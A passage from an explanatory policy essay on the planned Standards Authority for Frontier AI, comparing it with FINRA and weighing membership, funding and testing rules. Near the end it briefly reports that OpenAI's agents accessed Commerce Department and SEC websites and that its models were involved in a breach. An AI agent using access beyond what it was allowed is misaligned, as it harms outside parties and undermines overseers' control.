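which is lowest when $n = \sqrt{F/c}$. If the laboratory costs $3.6 million and $c$ is $100,000, the best size is six. Each member bears $1.22 million in a group of five, $1.20 million in a group of six and $1.21 million in a group of seven. If $c$ is only $1,000, the best size is 60.

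The value of $c$ is low for a published test and high for a laboratory that handles unreleased models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy researchers expect a body with early access to every frontier developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Each developer that joins would make it a more valuable target.

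Buchanan's theory has a serious limitation here, because a club considers only its own members. Unlike a swimmer who doesn't join a swimming club, an AI developer outside a safety consortium can cause an accident that hurts everyone. In the example, admitting a seventh company would cost the first six about $14,000 each, or $86,000 in total, so they would turn it away. If membership would make that company's models safer by an amount worth $1 million to the public, turning it away would leave society worse off. The newcomer could solve the problem by paying an extra $86,000.

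The case for starting small also depends on later companies wanting to join. Downs and colleagues' strategy of admitting reluctant members late works only if the benefits of membership make up for the strict rule. Customers could provide such a benefit by buying only from members, much as brands in the Bangladesh Accord had to stop buying from factories that refused repairs. If membership costs $50 million, a company that earns $10 billion should join to protect even 1% of its business, but a start-up that earns $20 million shouldn't join even if all its customers insist.

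Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already agree on some points. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that their leaders all want outside testing of frontier models before release and a US-led system that sets standards and can limit access to models it considers too dangerous. But the companies differ on who should be able to stop a release, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic wants an agency that can block releases, Google prefers that developers certify their own compliance, and OpenAI's policy agenda doesn't address the question. The power to block a release is probably the most important one a safety body could have, so even three companies may struggle to agree on a strong rule.

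### From Hassabis's essay to a private plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the proposal behind the current plan. It called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

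The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any organisation whose model exceeded the threshold would become a "Frontier Lab". These labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This rule would cover foreign and open models too, but not models below the threshold. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

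The essay quickly won support beyond the three companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

The White House was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to unnamed people cited in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan was meant partly to make government action more predictable. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to another model at the government's request. A White House official confirmed only that the administration was considering several proposals.

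That effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, Stan reports. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

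### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites unnamed people as saying that the talks had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits.

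Most of the details also come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, reported that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Their tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李's summary of that report, the Authority would have four main tasks:

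- support outside tests of models before deployment
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that the Center had enough resources.

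The companies were also considering people to run the Authority, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. They hadn't yet contacted others on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

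The membership rules were also undecided. The working group didn't expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers, but the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models reached a threshold set by benchmarks the Authority would write. Stan notes that the reports don't describe any enforcement powers.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Authority had launched. Its relationship with the White House Accord, which all three companies signed, is unclear. The accord's signatories promised to meet and establish standards, so they may want the Authority to do that work, or they may no longer see a need for it. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the accord gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish companies.

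### How FINRA governs more than 3,200 firms

FINRA is good evidence that a self-regulatory body can have thousands of members and still make binding rules. But its members can't simply leave if they dislike a rule. The Securities Exchange Act requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to a registered association, and for nearly all of them that means FINRA. The SEC oversees FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

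FINRA's history also suggests that a voluntary body can take a long time to become compulsory. Congress allowed brokers to form such associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered the following year. Membership was optional, but the law gave brokers a strong reason to join by letting members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other. Without that permission, competitors that agreed to treat outsiders worse could have faced an antitrust case. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983, 44 years after the association registered. Hassabis expects the change from voluntary to compulsory to come quickly once the tests work, but Congress or a willing agency would have to make it.

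| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 3,200 brokerage firms | Three planning it, with membership rules undecided |
| Why a company belongs | The law requires it | Its own choice |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Candidates for chair under discussion |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None planned |
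| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not described |

The law matters so much because expulsion can cost a broker its entire business. Under the audit model used above for the chemical industry, if that business is worth $20 million and cheating saves $100,000, auditing just over 16 of 3,200 firms a year would deter cheating. If membership were worth only $1 million, it would take more than 320 audits a year.

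The Standards Authority could easily inspect every member every year if it had only a few, but staying small wouldn't make expulsion a larger penalty. Suppose a developer could earn $200 million by breaking the rules and releasing a model a month early, and membership was worth $50 million. The developer would gain $150 million overall, even if the Authority always caught and expelled it.

A body with legal power may not use it. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year, although an outside consultancy found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. The consultancy isn't neutral, because it advises law firms that bring securities cases. A complaint from Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, is harder to dismiss. He has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine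 of several million dollars than to comply.

Funding from members could be part of the problem. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations analysis warns that public representatives can acquire conflicts of interest over time. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid rating agencies to grade their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. An AI body would depend on fewer, richer funders than FINRA does, so losing one would hurt it more.

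### A private regulator with a public supervisor

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) had already proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" with more legal power than the planned Authority. Industry would pay for it, and its board would combine independent directors with company representatives. A government agency, such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise it and could veto its decisions. A private body could pay higher salaries than the government and might update its tests faster. The agency could step in if the body became too lenient.

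Google's plan would begin with checks on developers' procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside firm would check every year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a much newer model, the developer would also have to confirm that it had done so. Audits of the models would come later, once the organisation had adopted suitable standards. The first stage may have little effect, since Responsible Care's certificates had no clear effect on pollution or accidents. Google also wants audit reports to go confidentially to the organisation, which would protect secrets but leave customers unable to compare developers.

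The organisations Google gives as examples differ widely in power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes binding rules for electricity grids, under a federal regulator that can enforce them. Google also lists the American Medical Association, but doctors can practise without joining it, and state boards issue their licences. An AI body modelled on the grid corporation could keep an unsafe product off the market, while one modelled on the medical association could mostly give advice.

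The SEC can delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, and the electricity example shows that Congress gave the federal energy regulator a similar role. Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to do this is therefore too strong. Congress could create a similar role for AI. The SEC's existing powers concern securities, so the agency would probably need a new law before it could stop a developer from releasing a model.

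Some critics don't think a supervised private body would be enough. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that such a body can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for a voluntary start but wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a precise plan for making the system compulsory. A fixed date would make that plan more credible, because if the founders decide when their tests are good enough to become law, they can keep delaying.

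### Meta's objection to reviews before release

Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). According to Pielemeier and colleagues' summary of its published position, Meta rejects reviews before release on the grounds that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. Meta proposes instead that each company lend the government technical staff and give it models that are still being trained.

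Meta's proposal has an advantage over a review that starts 30 days before release, which may come too late to fix a problem that began early in training and would miss what a company does with the model internally. But it doesn't mention outside audits, and the government would need enough experts to use the access. The proposal also leaves each company to deal with the government separately, so a developer could learn little from problems at its rivals.

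The delay may be shorter than Meta fears. If companies submit a model while they finish preparing its release, a 30-day review might add only a week or two. How much a delay hurts a company also depends on how close its nearest competitor is. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive American models, so even a short delay could now matter commercially. A rule for every company selling in the United States would reduce this problem, because Moonshot's products would have to wait there too.

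Meta does take part in some kinds of coordination. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and it signed the White House Accord two weeks after Gold's report. It seems more willing to join agreements when no one else can delay its products.

### Who writes the rules?

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses, objects to who would be in charge. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reports that he agrees AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. He also opposes leaving safety to a small group of Silicon Valley companies, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

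Cohere has a commercial interest in this, because customers might prefer a rival with a safety certificate. It might not have to take the tests, since Hassabis would exempt companies whose models are below the frontier. But an exempt company could still legitimately complain that the founders would write the rules without it, and that its next model might be powerful enough for those rules to apply.

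Independent directors are the usual answer, and Hassabis would reserve places for them. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis goes further and divides up a standards body's work. People who define what counts as safe would receive no money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment, possibly through MLCommons, and evaluation would have its own structure and funding. This would make it much harder for a large funder to get a test that suits its own model. It would also require new funding, probably from governments or foundations, which could have preferences of their own.

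Foreign governments may share some of Cohere's concerns. According to the same analysis, allies in Europe and Asia will probably be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. A small founding group can agree quickly partly because its members come from one country, but that may also make its rules less attractive to other countries.

### Could costly tests shut out small developers?

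A fixed testing fee can protect large companies from competition even if nobody intends it to. If a full set of tests costs $5 million, a developer that earns $10 billion spends 0.05% of its income on them, while one that earns $20 million spends 25%. The larger developer might therefore be happy to accept expensive tests, since they cost it relatively little and keep some competitors away.

Exempting models below the frontier would help most start-ups. It wouldn't help a small company that builds a very capable model cheaply, because the company would face the entire cost as soon as its model crossed the threshold. The consortium could charge fees in proportion to revenue, so that large members paid for most of the testing. The founders may dislike subsidising a rival, but they would benefit if the tests found a danger that could damage the whole industry.

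Open-weight developers have another problem because they publish their models' weights, which lets anyone copy and run the models. Hassabis expects developers to help fix serious vulnerabilities found after release, but a developer can't force strangers to update or delete their copies. A safety body therefore has more reason to test a powerful open-weight model before release, while its developer can still keep it private. Leaving such models out of the first round would make the Authority easier to start, but the Authority would then miss some of the mistakes that would be hardest to reverse.

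李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Authority would become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say in its standards. Giving these developers board seats, as Hassabis suggests, would help only if they could influence the choice of tests.

### Accidents outside the group

A strict rule for three companies does not make a fourth company safer. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. If three of them join a consortium that halves each member's risk, that chance falls only to 8.2%, compared with 4.9% if all ten join.

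Starting with only the leaders looks much better if they pose most of the danger. Suppose instead that three leading developers each have a 3% chance of an accident and the other seven each have a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one accident is then 9.4%, and halving the leaders' risk reduces it to 5.1%. Admitting the other seven immediately would add little.

Some recent evidence fits the second case. OpenAI, one of the companies planning the Authority, had models involved in the Hugging Face breach. According to Görgen, it also confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC. A group of three could have worked on problems like these without waiting for anyone else. But leading companies attract more scrutiny, so similar incidents at smaller developers may be less likely to become public.

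The balance would also change as other companies caught up. Members might lose customers to less careful rivals, which would then have more money to train powerful models. A compulsory test for the US market would cover commercial developers abroad, but Kahn notes that it wouldn't stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military. Preventing that would take an agreement between governments, however many companies joined the consortium.

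### Three ways to admit others

A capability threshold is the most developed way to decide who joins. Google would first set the threshold at $10^{26}$ floating-point operations, the amount of calculation used to train a model. This is easy to apply, but Google considers it a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. It would soon switch to testing whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones.

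The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* instead uses a relative threshold for membership. A frontier model must outperform all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum chose this broad definition to include companies beyond the current leaders. But the threshold rises as models improve, so a developer that falls too far behind no longer qualifies, even if its models are more dangerous than the leaders' were a few years earlier.

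The choice between a fixed test of danger and a relative threshold could determine whether an AI consortium becomes very large. Suppose it costs $900 million this year to train a model that could help make a biological weapon, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After four years it would be about $11 million, which hundreds of companies might be able to afford. A fixed test would require every company that trained such a model to join, while a relative threshold could keep the group at six or ten members and leave out most of the companies with dangerous models. Hassabis's plan to update the benchmarks regularly could lead to either result, depending on whether the updates measure new dangers or just keep up with the best models.

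Companies that haven't yet reached the threshold could take part as observers. They could attend meetings and comment on draft standards, but not vote or see details of unreleased models. Cohere, for example, could object to a test before having to take it. Observers would give staff more comments to read, but they couldn't block a decision. Observer status would be less useful if members ignored those comments, and it wouldn't by itself make an observer's models safer.

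The third option is to make obligations rise with the danger of a model. Suppose 100 small developers each take a $50,000 screening test, and the five whose models show worrying abilities then take the full $5 million test. This would cost $30 million, compared with $500 million for fully testing all 100. The savings depend on a reliable first test. A developer could train its model to do well on known questions, so Hassabis wants the standards body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret from the labs.

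| Way to grow | What a newcomer has to do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Accept full obligations once a model reaches a set level | Membership doesn't depend on rivals' approval | Costs can jump suddenly, and the choice of benchmark decides who must join |
| Observer status | Very little | Outsiders can criticise rules before those rules apply to them | Their models may remain untested |
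| Obligations that rise with risk | Take a cheap test, then a full one if needed | Small developers can afford to take part | The first test may miss a dangerous model |

A consortium could use all three by inviting any developer to observe, screening every new model that might be dangerous, and requiring full membership of any company whose model fails the screening. The founders would need to write these rules before they launched, because once they have a certificate that customers want, each has a commercial reason to keep rivals from getting one. Hassabis's proposal would avoid a vote on each newcomer, because any organisation that built a model meeting the criteria would qualify. The founders could still keep a rival out by changing the criteria, so the people who choose the benchmarks shouldn't work for any of the companies that have to meet them.
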